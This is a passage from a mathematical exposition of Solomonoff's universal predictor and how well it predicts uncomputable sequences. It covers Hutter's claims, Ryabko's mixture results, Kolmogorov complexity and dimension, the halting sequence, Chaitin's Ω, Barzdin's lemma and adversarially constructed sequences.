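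The zero weight does affect predictions about the whole infinite sequence. V'yugin's theorem implies that M gives probability zero to the set of sequences typical of this coin, and no finite number of tosses can change that. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) shows that every predictor, computable or not, has the same problem with all but countably many biases. This is because the sets of sequences whose share of ones converges to different values of θ do not overlap, and only countably many non-overlapping sets can have positive probability. No rival to M can therefore avoid this failure for every coin.

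### Hutter's claim about uncomputable environments

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) states that Solomonoff's method "even performs well (actually better) in non-computable environments". Hutter repeated this claim in the 2007 paper and gave an argument for it. Hutter thinks uncomputable environments can safely be ignored, but offers the argument to readers who worry that M might fail on something as ordinary as a coin with an uncomputable bias.

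The standard Bayesian method for a family of sources with continuous parameters, such as all coins or all Markov chains of a given order, spreads its prior over all parameter values. It therefore gives positive density to the neighbourhood of uncomputable values, whereas M gives each such value zero weight. The mixture over all values is usually a computable predictor, as Laplace's rule is, even though most of the sources in it are uncomputable. M therefore dominates the mixture, so even when the true value is uncomputable, M's excess loss exceeds the mixture's by at most a constant.

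M is proven "better" only on the computable members of the family. For a family with d parameters, the excess loss of the standard mixture typically grows as (d/2) log₂ n on every source in the family, including the simple ones. On a computable source μ, M's excess loss never exceeds K(μ) plus a constant. On the uncomputable members, Hutter proves only that M is not much worse.

Even the advantage on computable sources can take a long time to appear. Laplace's rule has an excess loss of about 10 bits on a million tosses of a fair coin. If K(μ) plus the constant were 100 bits, the guarantee for M would be better than Laplace's loss only after more than 2^200 tosses, when ½ log₂ n exceeds 100. M might do better much sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

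Hutter also states more generally that M's average excess loss tends to zero on a source if some computable predictor's does. This covers many uncomputable sources, but not those that every computable predictor predicts badly. The 2007 abstract claims good performance in uncomputable environments without stating this condition, which is more than the proof supports.

Sterkenburg accepts that nobody can rule out uncomputable sequences in advance, and compares the defence of universal prediction with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach tried to prove that induction works whenever success is possible, not that it always works. The corresponding claim for M, which follows from the regret bound, is that M has a low loss whenever some computable predictor does.

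### A sequence that is 99% computable

The coin is a random source, but the same bound applies to a single fixed sequence. Suppose a sequence agrees with a computable one except on 1% of its bits. Used as a model, the program for the computable sequence gives probability zero to every bit it gets wrong, so its log-loss becomes infinite at the first mistake. A model can avoid this by running the program and giving each bit it prints a probability of 0.99.

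When the program is right, this model loses −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits. When the program is wrong, the model loses −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits. The average is

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits per bit.

Over a million bits, M's total loss is therefore at most about 81,000 bits, plus the length of the program and a constant. A predictor that always gave probability one half would lose a million bits.

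For an error rate of γ, the corresponding average loss is the binary entropy, H(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ). It tends to zero as γ does, but not in proportion. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, reduces the loss only about sevenfold, to about 0.011 bits per bit of the sequence. If computable sequences can match a sequence with arbitrarily low error rates, M's average loss on it tends to zero.

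The 1% must include infinitely many errors if the sequence is uncomputable. If there were only finitely many, a program could store their positions, generate the computable sequence, and flip the bits at those positions. This would print the whole target sequence, so the target would be computable. Leshem states the corresponding fact for computable predictors that see the earlier bits of the true sequence and guess the next bit. A sequence is computable exactly when some such predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

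Seeing the earlier bits can greatly improve prediction. In the sequence discussed above, where each toss appears at infinitely many positions, a predictor can copy a toss wherever it reappears. New tosses appear only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the first million bits contain 20 of them. A computable source that tosses a fair coin at those positions and copies elsewhere loses 20 bits over those million bits. M therefore loses at most 20 bits plus a constant, even though every computable sequence differs from the target on a share of bits that does not shrink to zero.

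If the errors have no pattern, no predictor can do better than 0.081 bits per bit on the sequence with 1% errors. Ryabko considers all sequences in which the long-run share of ones is exactly one third, and finds that the best average loss a predictor can guarantee across the whole set is H(1/3), or about 0.918 bits per bit. The same reasoning applies to all sequences that disagree with a known computable sequence at a long-run rate of 1%, because predicting such a sequence amounts to predicting where the disagreements fall. No predictor, even an uncomputable one, can guarantee less than 0.081 bits per bit on all of them.

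If the errors have a pattern, a better model may exist. Suppose the program errs at half of the positions that are multiples of 50 and nowhere else. A source that tosses a fair coin at multiples of 50 and copies the program's output elsewhere loses only 0.02 bits per bit. M's mixture already includes this source, so M predicts nearly as well in the long run.

A low log-loss only loosely limits the number of wrong guesses. Whenever M's preferred bit is wrong, M gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so its log-loss grows by at least one bit. A total loss of 81,000 bits therefore allows up to 81,000 wrong guesses in a million, or about 8%, whereas someone who trusted the program would be wrong 1% of the time. If the program's errors come from a random process with a fixed 1% rate, Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies and M's error rate also approaches 1%. For an arbitrary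 pattern of errors, the log-loss bound guarantees only that M's error rate is at most about 8%.

### When countably many models are enough

A predictor built from countably many programs can predict a coin of any bias well, even though there are uncountably many possible biases. Ryabko considers any set of sources, however large, and shows that if some predictor's average excess loss tends to zero on every source in the set, then a weighted mixture of countably many members of the set also achieves this. For coins, the members with rational biases are enough, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every bias.

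This doesn't fully answer the objection to M, because a countable mixture need not be computable. If the set's only member is an uncomputable source, the required mixture is that source itself, and M may contain no model close to it. M needs computable models that approximate the sources in the set. The rational coins meet this condition, since a program can calculate each coin's probabilities.

Ryabko also gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that, for every source in the set, some countable list contains sources whose average excess loss relative to it is arbitrarily small. Then a mixture of the listed sources succeeds with any positive weights. But a predictor can also succeed when no such list exists. Ryabko's example is the set of all sequences with fewer than √n zeros among the first n bits. There are uncountably many of these sequences, so most of them are uncomputable. None of them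 is a usable model for another, because it gives probability zero to the first bit where the two differ.

Yet a computable source that assigns a probability of about 1/n to a zero at step n predicts all of these sequences well. The first million bits contain fewer than 1,000 zeros, and each adds at most about 20 bits to the log loss. The ones add about 20 bits in total. The total loss is therefore below about 20,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per symbol, and the average tends to zero as the sequence continues. The same bound holds for M, plus a constant.

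The choice of weights matters when no single model predicts the whole sequence well. In another of Ryabko's examples, hypothesis k predicts k zeros followed by ones forever, and the data are all zeros. Every hypothesis eventually fails, so the predictor always depends on those with a larger k. If the weights are proportional to 1/k², the total loss on a million zeros is about 21 bits. If the weights are 2^(−k), the loss is 999,999 bits, almost the same as the million bits lost by a predictor that always gives zero and one equal probability.

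This qualifies Sterkenburg's argument that M's preference for short programs adds little to its success. Any positive weights suffice in the long run if a fixed model is good enough for each error level, but the weights must not fall too fast if the best model keeps changing as the data grow. M's weights fall slowly enough in Ryabko's example, because the number k can be described in about log₂ k bits plus smaller terms, so the weight of hypothesis k falls not much faster than 1/k.

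### Stationary sources

The approximation argument for coins also works for stationary sources, where the next bit may depend on earlier bits. A source is stationary if each pattern has the same probability at every position in the sequence. The dependence may extend arbitrarily far back, and the probabilities may be uncomputable.

A Markov model of order k predicts the next bit from only the last k bits. It needs 2^k numbers, one for the probability of a 1 after each possible string of k bits. Let h(k) be the average log-loss of a forecaster who knows the source's true probabilities but sees only the last k bits. Seeing more bits cannot increase this loss, so h(k) never rises as k grows. It approaches a limit h, the long-run average loss of a forecaster who knows the source and sees the whole past.

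Rounding the 2^k probabilities to fractions, without rounding any positive probability down to zero, gives a computable model with an average excess loss of h(k) − h plus a small loss from rounding. We can make the first part as small as we like by increasing k, and the second by rounding more finely. So for any error level above zero, every stationary source has a computable model whose average excess loss is below that level, and M's average excess loss tends to zero on every stationary source.

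As with the coin, one computable mixture can replace the whole collection. Ryabko credits the first such mixture to a 1988 paper by a namesake, Boris Ryabko. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) describes a version that learns the probabilities for each order from the data and averages over all orders. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) uses a related mixture and notes that it is computable but far too slow for practical compression. This slowness does not affect the bound on M, which depends on a program's length, not its running time.

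The number of contexts limits how much a longer memory helps. Learning one probability from m observations adds at most about ½ log₂ m + 1 bits of loss. With a million bits of data spread evenly over the contexts, a model of order 10 has 1,024 probabilities to learn, which adds about 6,100 bits in total, or 0.006 bits per bit of data. A model of order 16 has 65,536 probabilities to learn, which adds about 194,000 bits, or 0.19 bits per bit of data. Order 16 is worthwhile only if the extra six bits of memory reduce the rest of the loss by more than about 0.19 bits per bit of data.

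These results are about averages, so M's probabilities can still be far from the true ones at infinitely many steps, provided that such steps become rare. *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (2020) proves that, under a mild condition, a measure that achieves the lowest possible average loss on every stationary ergodic source also gives a predictor with the lowest possible long-run rate of wrong guesses. A stationary source is ergodic if all of its long-run frequencies can be learned from one endless run.

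No predictor has a guaranteed rate of improvement that holds for all stationary sources. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times, and a source then repeats the resulting block forever, starting from a random point. The source is stationary, and a forecaster who knows the block needs only about 20 bits to find the starting point. Anyone else must expect to lose about a million bits during the first pass. M can predict the later passes well, but the block could equally have been a billion bits long. A predictor that gave uncomputable sequences positive weight would face the same delay, because it would also have to learn the block.

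Some sources that are not stationary also have good computable models. Ryabko discusses sources that behave like a coin whose bias changes abruptly at arbitrary times. Suppose the bias changes 100 times in a million tosses, with no computable rule for the times or the biases. A computable model can allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of a change at each toss and relearn the bias after every change. Not knowing the times of the changes adds about 1,500 bits to the model's total loss, and relearning the biases adds about 800. M's total excess loss is therefore at most about 2,300 bits, or 0.0023 bits per toss, plus M's constant overhead relative to the model. If changes continue at this rate, the excess per toss need not tend to zero. More frequent changes raise it, and if the bias can jump between 0 and 1 at every toss, the source can produce any sequence.

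## Uncomputable sequences that computable models approximate badly

The approximation argument establishes a low loss for M only on data that some computable model predicts well. Many uncomputable sequences have no such model, and the regret bound alone does not determine how much M loses on them. That loss depends on the length of the shortest description of the data. M loses almost nothing on some of these sequences, even though every computable predictor does badly on them. On others, neither M nor any computable predictor does better than coin tossing.

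### Average loss is information per bit

M's total log-loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x), which stays close to the Kolmogorov complexity K(x). The upper bound is easy to prove. The universal machine can run the shortest self-delimiting program for x and print the result, so random input produces x with probability at least 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. M's loss is therefore at most K(x) plus a constant.

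For the other direction, take any string x of n bits and multiply M(x) by 2^(−K(n)). These products, added up over all finite strings, come to at most 1, because M's probabilities for the strings of any one length sum to at most 1 and the numbers 2^(−K(n)) do too. A program can also approximate each product from below. Lutz, in *The Dimensions of Individual Strings and Sequences*, cites a theorem by Levin and Gregory Chaitin which implies that no such assignment exceeds 2^(−K(x)) by more than a constant factor. K(x) is therefore at most M's loss plus K(n) plus a constant. Writing c for a large enough constant, we get

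K(x) − K(n) − c ≤ total log-loss of M on x ≤ K(x) + c.

K(n) is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, which is 29 bits for a string of a million bits. As n grows, K(n)/n and c/n both go to zero, so the gap between M's average loss and K(first n bits)/n does too. We call this ratio the information per bit.

Lutz reached the same quantity through gambling. A gambler bets on each bit of a sequence in turn, and the house multiplies the stake on the correct bit by 2^s. The game is fair when s = 1 and unfavourable when s is smaller. Lutz allows only strategies that a program can approximate from below, and defines the dimension of a sequence as the lowest s above which some such strategy makes the gambler's capital unbounded. A gambler who divides each stake in proportion to M's probabilities has a capital of 2^(sn − L) after n bits, where L is M's total loss. By dominance, no other permitted strategy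 does better by more than a constant factor. The capital is therefore unbounded if s is larger than the lower limit of L/n, which is the lowest value to which L/n keeps returning. This gives Elvira Mayordomo's theorem that the dimension is the lower limit of K(first n bits)/n.

The ratio may never settle, so a second number describes its upper limit. Athreya, Hitchcock and colleagues call this number the strong dimension in *Effective Strong Dimension, Algorithmic Information, and Computational Complexity*, and show that it comes from requiring the gambler's capital to grow and stay large. They also construct sequences with any chosen pair of values for the two numbers. For example, padding blocks of algorithmically random bits with zeros can make M's average loss swing between 0.1 and 0.9. The random bits make up a tenth of the sequence in some stretches and nine tenths in others. The switches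 come after 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 blocks, then after 2^65,536, so that each long stretch outweighs everything before it in the average.

The padding positions in such a sequence are computable, so a computable source can fill them in and choose the other bits by fair coin tosses. Its average loss swings in the same way as M's, so the swings are not due to a defect in M.

Computable sequences all have dimension zero, but uncomputable ones can have any dimension from zero to one. Lutz proves that even among limit-computable sequences, every limit-computable number in that range is the dimension of some sequence. A typical sequence of tosses of a coin with a computable bias has dimension equal to the binary entropy of the bias, about 0.88 if the probability of a 1 is 0.3. Knowing only that a sequence is uncomputable is therefore not enough to estimate M's average loss on it.

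The value also depends on how the data are written down. *Point-to-set Principle and Constructive Dimension Faithfulness* (Nandakumar, Pulari and Akhil S, 2024) discusses results showing that rewriting a number in another base preserves its dimension, but converting it to a continued fraction may not.

### The halting sequence costs M almost nothing

Suppose someone knows that exactly 412,077 of the first million programs halt. They can run all million side by side and stop as soon as 412,077 have halted. The rest will never halt, so this one number, which takes about 20 bits, determines the first million bits of the halting sequence.

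M is not given the count, but its mixture includes a program for every possible count. If the count in a program is too high, the program waits forever for one more program to halt and prints nothing. If the count is too low, the program stops waiting too early and prints a 0 for some program that does halt, which contradicts the data. Only the program with the right count keeps its weight.

A count that is right for the first million programs is no use for the next million. Gács gives a proof that instead uses the count for the next power of two, which here is 2^20. The program must store the exponent 20, which takes about 10 bits in self-delimiting form, and the count, which takes up to 21 bits. M's total loss on the first million bits is therefore at most about 31 bits plus a constant. For n bits, it is at most about log₂ n plus terms that grow much more slowly.

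The argument works for any computably enumerable set, which is a set whose members a program can list, even if no program can list the non-members. The statements that a formal system can prove form such a set. M's average loss tends to zero on the sequence that has a 1 for each member and a 0 for each non-member.

The total description is only slightly longer than that of a computable sequence. To print the first n bits of a computable sequence, a program needs n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For a computably enumerable set, it also needs the count, which brings the total to about 2 log₂ n bits. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* (Kummer) proves that some of these sets need 2 log₂ n bits, up to a constant, at infinitely many lengths. It also cites Chaitin's result that if log₂ n bits plus a constant are enough at every length, the set is computable.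 (Both results use programs that need not be self-delimiting.) Describing the first million bits of an uncomputable sequence can therefore take only about 20 bits more than for a computable one.

### Ω costs every computable predictor one bit per bit

The first n digits of Chaitin's number Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt, and Gács uses this to show that the digits have no short description. A program that contains the digits can run those that halt, list their outputs, and print the first string that is not on the list. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so any description of the digits must be at least n bits long, up to a constant.

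M's average loss on Ω is therefore one bit per digit, the same as for a predictor that always assigns probability one half to each possible next digit. A sharper theorem, a closely related form of which Lutz credits to Claus-Peter Schnorr, implies that M's total loss on the first n digits is at least n minus a constant.

Since M loses at least n bits minus a constant on the first n digits of Ω, the regret bound implies that any computable predictor ν loses at least n − K(ν) bits minus a constant. A predictor with a 1,000-bit description can therefore beat coin tossing by at most about 1,000 bits, however long it runs. It could achieve most of this gain by storing nearly 1,000 digits of Ω and assigning probability one half to each later digit.

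The rival's mistakes also contain no pattern that a second program could exploit. *Sequential-Innovation Reducibility and the Innovation Spectrum* (2026) studies the sequence that has a 1 wherever a computable predictor guesses wrong. If the data are algorithmically random, this sequence is too, even if a program selects in advance which positions to predict and ignores the others.

M therefore predicts Ω as well as any computable predictor, to within a constant, despite the zero weight. Only a predictor with access to uncomputable information could do better by more than a constant.

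### Barzdin's lemma

M predicts the halting sequence with almost no loss, but M is uncomputable, so it is a separate question how well a computable predictor can do.

In 1968 Janis Barzdin proved two results about the sequences of computably enumerable sets, which Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) state together in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*. Let C(x | n) be the length of the shortest program that prints x from the input n, and let C^t(x | n) be the length of the shortest such program that finishes within t(n) steps.

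1. For every computably enumerable set, C(first n bits | n) is at most log₂ n plus a constant.
2. There is a computably enumerable set such that, for every computable time limit t, C^t(first n bits | n) is at least c_t · n for every n. Here c_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on t.

The first part is the counting argument again. The second part is that, for some of these sets, the short description is useless under any time limit that a program can calculate beforehand, even one like 2^(2^(2^n)) steps.

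This has a direct consequence for prediction. Take any computable predictor Q, and suppose that it loses L bits on the first n bits of Barzdin's sequence. We can turn Q into a compression method with a technique called arithmetic coding:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 among all strings of n bits, and give each string a piece as wide as the probability Q assigns to it.
2. The true string gets a piece of width 2^(−L), so a binary fraction of about L + 2 digits is enough to identify that piece.
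3. To recover the string, run Q from the beginning and, at each bit, see which part of the interval contains the fraction.

Q gives an answer for every possible history, so a program can compute, for each n, a time limit t long enough to decode any string of n bits. The compressed description has about L bits and decodes within time t, so L must be at least c_t · n minus a constant, by the second part of the lemma.

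Every computable predictor thus loses at a positive average rate on this sequence, while M's average loss tends to zero. A predictor with c_t = 0.01 would lose about 10,000 bits or more on the first million, compared with about 31 bits plus a constant for M. Approximation by computable models cannot explain M's success here, because no single computable model predicts the sequence nearly as well. Hutter's defence of M in uncomputable environments relies on such models, so it does not cover a class of sequences that M predicts well.

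The lemma gives no single rate for all predictors, because c_t can shrink as the time limit grows. It allows a series of ever slower predictors with average losses of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Daylight and colleagues obtain a fixed rate by choosing the time limit first and then constructing a sequence for which C^t(first n bits | n) is at least n/4 − log₂ n at every length. Some of these sequences are computable, so M's total loss on them is bounded, but a predictor that decodes within the limit loses at least about a quarter of a bit per bit. A time limit can therefore cause the same gap between M and other predictors even when the data are computable.

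### The halting sequence on a standard machine

Barzdin's set is a special construction, but the halting sequence is similarly hard to approximate if the programming language is reasonable. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) call a machine effectively optimal if, for every other machine, some program can translate that machine's programs into programs for this one, adding at most a constant number of bits.

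Suppose we list programs in order of length, and the translation adds at most 10 bits. There are about 1,024 times as many strings of up to n + 10 bits as of up to n bits, so translation moves a program at most about 2,000 times further down the list. We can turn each question of the form "is i in Barzdin's set?" into a question about whether a program halts. The first 2,000·n bits of the halting sequence then contain the answers to the first n questions. If a computable predictor had an average loss close to zero on the halting sequence, we could use it to compress Barzdin's sequence within a computable time limit, which would contradict the lemma. So on an effectively optimal machine, every computable predictor loses at a positive rate on the halting sequence.

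This result depends on the definition of a computable predictor, which requires an answer after every finite history, including histories that will never occur. *Sequential-Innovation Reducibility and the Innovation Spectrum* treats this requirement as essential. Without it, a program can predict the halting sequence very well.

Before predicting which n-bit programs halt, this program runs every shorter program that the earlier bits mark with a 1 until it halts. It then runs each n-bit program for T, the longest of those running times, and predicts that any still running will never halt. The predicting program always reaches an answer if the earlier bits are correct, but it runs forever if one of them falsely marks a program as halting.

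The number of n-bit programs that halt later than T stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n. From any number as large as T, we can find a string that no program shorter than n bits prints, so describing such a number takes about n bits. If at least 2^j of the n-bit programs halt later than T, we can take the total number of programs of up to n bits that halt and replace its last j binary digits with zeros. Waiting until that many programs have halted takes longer than T, so we can use the remaining digits to describe a number larger than T in about n − j bits. Since such a description needs about n bits, j must be small.

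This predictor mispredicts only a constant number of the 2^n programs of length n. M's mixture includes it because a semimeasure may stop assigning probability on some histories. A computable mixture cannot include it because no program can determine in advance which histories would make the predictor wait forever. The leak of probability that looked like a defect in M therefore allows M to do so well on the halting sequence. The running times are useless in practice because T grows faster than any computable function of n.

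### Deciding whether most programs halt

A halting decider has a harder task than a predictor, because it must decide whether a program halts without access to the earlier bits of the halting sequence. How often it can be right depends on the machine that runs the programs.

Joel Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov found a program that almost always correctly decides whether a Turing machine halts, when the machine's tape has a left end. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) presents their result. A Turing machine has a finite number of states and a table of instructions, and at each step it writes a symbol, moves left or right, and changes state. The program runs the machine until the machine halts, falls off the end of the tape, or repeats a state. In the first two cases the program gives the answer, and in the third it stops without one. As the number of states grows, the share of machines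 in the third case tends to zero.

Most machines fall off the tape quickly. Until a randomly chosen machine repeats a state, each step uses an instruction it has not used before, so its position follows a random walk. A random walk that starts at the left end has about a 99.2% chance of falling off within 10,000 steps. The result is therefore more about the tape than about the halting problem. When Bienvenu and colleagues wrote in 2015, it was still an open question whether something similar holds for a tape that is infinite in both directions.

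Bienvenu and colleagues avoid such accidents by using optimal machines, which describe every string almost as briefly as any other machine does. They prove that no decider for these machines has an error rate that tends to zero. Their proof uses the count that makes the halting sequence easy for M, which is the number of halting programs of up to n bits. This number takes about n bits to describe. Suppose that a decider made at most 2^(n−d) errors on programs of up to n bits. Counting its positive answers would give the true count to within about 2^(n−d), and about n − d further bits would correct the difference. The count would then be described in about d fewer bits than it needs, so d cannot grow without limit, and the share of errors, 2^(−d), cannot tend to zero.

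They prove several further results:

- One positive error rate applies to all deciders on a given optimal machine. Every decider reaches or exceeds it, up to an arbitrarily small margin, at infinitely many lengths.
- For any error rate above zero, however small, some decider stays close to it or below it at infinitely many other lengths.
- Tossing coins does not help a decider to escape the first limit.
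- If a decider may decline to answer but may never be wrong, the outcome depends on the machine. On some optimal machines, such deciders can answer almost every question at infinitely many lengths. On effectively optimal machines, the share of unanswered questions never falls below a fixed positive level.

The second result is possible because the share of programs that halt keeps fluctuating as the length grows. A decider can store a fraction slightly below the highest value the share keeps returning to. At a length where the share is close to that value, the decider runs all programs until the stored fraction of them has halted, then classifies the rest as never halting. It is right about nearly all programs at these lengths, but that doesn't guarantee the same accuracy at all the lengths in between.

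On the halting sequence, however, M loses at most about log₂ n bits whether or not the machine has a one-way tape or is optimal, because the counting argument works for every computable list of programs.

### Matching a sequence and predicting it

A decider that always answers, right or wrong, produces a computable sequence that can be compared with the halting sequence bit by bit. Coarse computability measures this kind of agreement. *Asymptotic density and the coarse computability bound* defines the bound of a sequence, γ, as the highest density of agreement that computable sequences can achieve or approach. This is the lower density, so the agreement must hold at all sufficiently large lengths. The first result in the list above implies that γ is less than 1 for the halting sequence of an optimal machine.

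A sequence can have a low γ without being hard to predict. The same paper takes any uncomputable sequence A and repeats its nth bit at every position from n! to (n+1)! − 1. No computable sequence can agree with the result on more than half of the positions in the long run. If one did, a majority vote within each block would recover almost every bit of A, which would make A computable. The sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 agrees on half of the positions, so γ is exactly 1/2, the same as for Ω.

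Yet the repeated sequence is very easy to predict, because a computable source can toss a coin at the start of each block and repeat the result until the next block begins. The first million positions fall within the first nine blocks, so this source loses about 9 bits, and M loses at most that much plus a constant.

Some uncomputable sequences have an even lower γ of 0, which means that each computable sequence's share of agreement with them drops below 1%, or any other positive level, at infinitely many lengths. Since this includes the all-zeros and all-ones sequences, more than 99% of the bits are ones at some lengths and more than 99% are zeros at others. Near-total disagreement with a simple sequence is itself a regularity, and at each of these lengths M's average loss is at most about 0.08 bits per bit, plus a vanishing term.

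Computably enumerable sets show the same separation. Their γ can be any computable number in (0, 1], even though M's average loss on every such set tends to zero. So some such set is matched by no computable sequence at a density above 10%, yet M's total loss on its first million bits is only about 31 bits plus a constant.

| Sequence | γ | Average loss of computable predictors | Average loss of M |
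|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable bits repeated in factorial blocks | 1/2 | 0 for the best ones | 0 |
| Halting sequence of an effectively optimal machine | Less than 1 | Above 0 for each one | 0 |
| Typical tosses of a coin with 11% ones | 0.89 | About 0.5 for the best ones | About 0.5 |
| Ω | 1/2 | 1 for the best ones | 1 |

The table gives long-run average losses. The first and last rows have the same γ but opposite losses, so the fact that no program can match a sequence doesn't mean M must fail to predict it.

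### From information to error rates

Log-loss measures the quality of probabilities, but someone may care only about how many guesses are wrong. Leshem proves a bound that connects the two measures. If a computable predictor's long-run error rate on a sequence is at most γ, with γ ≤ 1/2, then the strong dimension of the sequence is at most the binary entropy H(γ).

The proof describes the sequence by listing the predictor's mistakes. Anyone who has the predictor and this list can rebuild the sequence by running the predictor from the start and flipping each wrong guess before moving to the next bit. There are about 2^(n·H(γ)) ways to choose a fraction γ of n positions, so the list takes about n·H(γ) bits.

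The bound also gives a minimum error rate for data with a given amount of information. If a sequence has a strong dimension of 0.5, every computable predictor is wrong at least about 11% of the time in the long run, because H(0.11) is about 0.5. The minimum for Ω is 50%.

However, information per bit does not determine the error rate exactly. A coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.11 produces about half a bit of information per toss, and someone who always guesses 0 is wrong 11% of the time. A source that alternates between a fair toss and a fixed 0 also averages half a bit of information per position, but the best predictor is wrong on half of the tosses, which is 25% of all positions. Leshem cites inequalities which imply that the lowest achievable error rate lies between these two rates for any stationary ergodic source with half a bit of information per bit.

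For the halting sequence, Leshem's bound gives a minimum of zero because the sequence's information per bit is zero. This lower limit is correct, but it doesn't show what a computable predictor can achieve. By Barzdin's lemma, every computable predictor must incur log-loss at a positive rate on the halting sequence of an effectively optimal machine. Its share of wrong guesses therefore can't tend to zero either. If it did, one could attach a small, slowly shrinking probability of error to each guess, and the average log-loss of the resulting forecasts would also tend to zero, which the lemma rules out.

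## Sequences built to defeat the predictor

M loses one bit per digit on Chaitin's number Ω, even though nobody designed Ω to defeat M. An adversary who knew M's probabilities could choose every bit to make M's forecasts as bad as possible. The adversary could also choose only half of the bits and let the rest follow a simple rule, which would test whether M can learn a rule mixed with uncomputable data.

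### Always choosing the less likely bit

After each string x, suppose the adversary compares M(x0) with M(x1) and picks the bit with the smaller value, or 0 if the two are equal. The two values sum to at most M(x), so the smaller is at most half of M(x). Each new bit therefore at least halves the probability, and

M(first n bits) ≤ 2^(−n).

M's total log-loss on this sequence is at least n bits, and at most n bits plus a constant because the mixture contains the fair coin. No choice of bits can make M more than a constant number of bits worse than a predictor that always gives probability one half.

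On the toy machine with five programs, the first bit is 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8, so the adversary picks 1. Only the copying program can print a 1 first, and it makes 0 and 1 equally likely for every later bit. The adversary picks 0 each time, which gives the sequence 1000…, and the toy machine's loss over the first n bits of this sequence is n + 2 bits. A universal machine would soon predict 1000… well, because one of its programs prints that sequence.

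On a universal machine, the adversary's sequence is algorithmically random. M's loss on any string x is at most K(x) plus a constant, and its loss on the first n bits of this sequence is at least n bits, so K(first n bits) is at least n minus a constant. According to *Predictability and Randomness* (2024), the random sequences are those on which the predictor that always gives one half is optimal. No computable predictor ν can beat M by more than K(ν) bits plus a constant, because the regret bound applies here as it does on Ω.

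M looks worse if we count wrong guesses. Someone who always guessed the bit that M rates more probable would be wrong whenever M's two probabilities differed, while someone who always guessed 0 would be wrong about half the time. But on this sequence the differences are tiny. Let d be the amount by which M's probability for the correct bit falls short of one half at a given step. M(first n bits) never falls below c · 2^(−n), so the values of d over the whole sequence add up to at most ½ ln(1/c). If c were 2^(−100), that limit would be about 35, and someone who guessed at random using M's probabilities would expect at most 35 more errors in a million guesses than someone tossing a fair coin.

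*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents the same construction against an arbitrary predictor. No predictor, computable or not, can do well on the sequence built from its own probabilities. Giving some uncomputable sequences positive prior weight would only change which sequence the predictor does badly on.

How hard the adversary's sequence is to produce depends on the predictor. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, which is the basis of Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument against computable predictors. Leike and Hutter use the same construction to prove that M's next-bit probabilities are not computable. If they were, the adversary's sequence would be computable too, and M would learn to predict it, but the sequence is built so that M never does.

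An adversary can also target M's individual probabilities rather than its total loss. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) constructs a sequence that passes every computable test for a computable source, yet on which some versions of M never converge to the source's probabilities. Solomonoff's convergence theorem allows such exceptions. M's total loss stays within a constant of the source's, so the effects of these deviations on the loss must nearly cancel. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes predicting with the computable source that best explains the data so far, which keeps the sum of squared errors finite on every sequence that is random in this sense.

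### A rule for every second bit

Suppose that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00110000110011…, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane remark that any child would quickly learn this rule. They ask whether Solomonoff induction learns it too, a question Hutter raised in 2004.

The question matters for classification. Suppose a predictor is given an image of a letter, predicts its label, and is then given the correct label before the next image. The data form one sequence that alternates between images and labels. A short program may be able to compute each label from its image even if no computable source generates the images.

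If the odd bits come from a computable source, so does the whole sequence, and M learns the rule. The argument behind Solomonoff's convergence theorem then bounds the expected sum of M's errors on the repeated bits, where an error is the probability M assigns to the wrong bit. The source assigns the wrong bit probability zero at each repeated bit, so an error of e adds at least e to the expected logarithm that dominance limits. The expected sum is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant, or about 693 for a source with a 1,000-bit description.

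If no computable source generates the odd bits, none generates the whole sequence, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to any of its bits, even if a simple rule determines half of them. The regret bound does apply, but it limits only the total loss. A source that tosses a coin for each odd bit and copies it to the next position loses a million bits on a million pairs, so M loses at most a million bits plus a constant. M could lose 1,000 bits less than this source on the odd positions and 1,000 bits more on the repeats without violating the bound.

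If M predicts the odd bits with little loss, it can't lose much on the repeats either. When the odd bits are the halting sequence, for example, M's total loss on a million pairs is at most about 31 bits plus a constant, so its loss on the repeats can't exceed that.

We could separate the two kinds of loss if M's mixture contained a hypothesis that copies M's probabilities at the odd positions and gives each repeat probability one. When we compared M with this hypothesis, the losses at the odd positions would cancel. But we cannot assume that the mixture contains it, because the mixture contains only semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and M's next-bit probabilities cannot be approximated that way.

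### What rescaling changes

Lattimore and colleagues found that the original M can fail on the repeated bits, while the rescaled version, M_norm, succeeds. The failure comes from programs that stop printing. The construction first finds a string after which M gives almost all of its probability to silence:

1. Choose a number n and start with the empty string.
2. Approximate M from below for the string's two one-bit extensions.
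3. Whenever an estimate passes 2^(−n), add the other bit to the string and return to step 2.

Each new bit excludes a branch with more than 2^(−n) of the probability, so fewer than 2^n bits can be added. The process ends at some string z whose two extensions each have probability at most 2^(−n). A short program can carry out these steps given only n, printing z as it goes and then waiting forever, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)). For n = 30, K(n) is about 10 bits, so the probability that any further bit follows z is at most about 2^(−19), or one in 500,000, ignoring constants.

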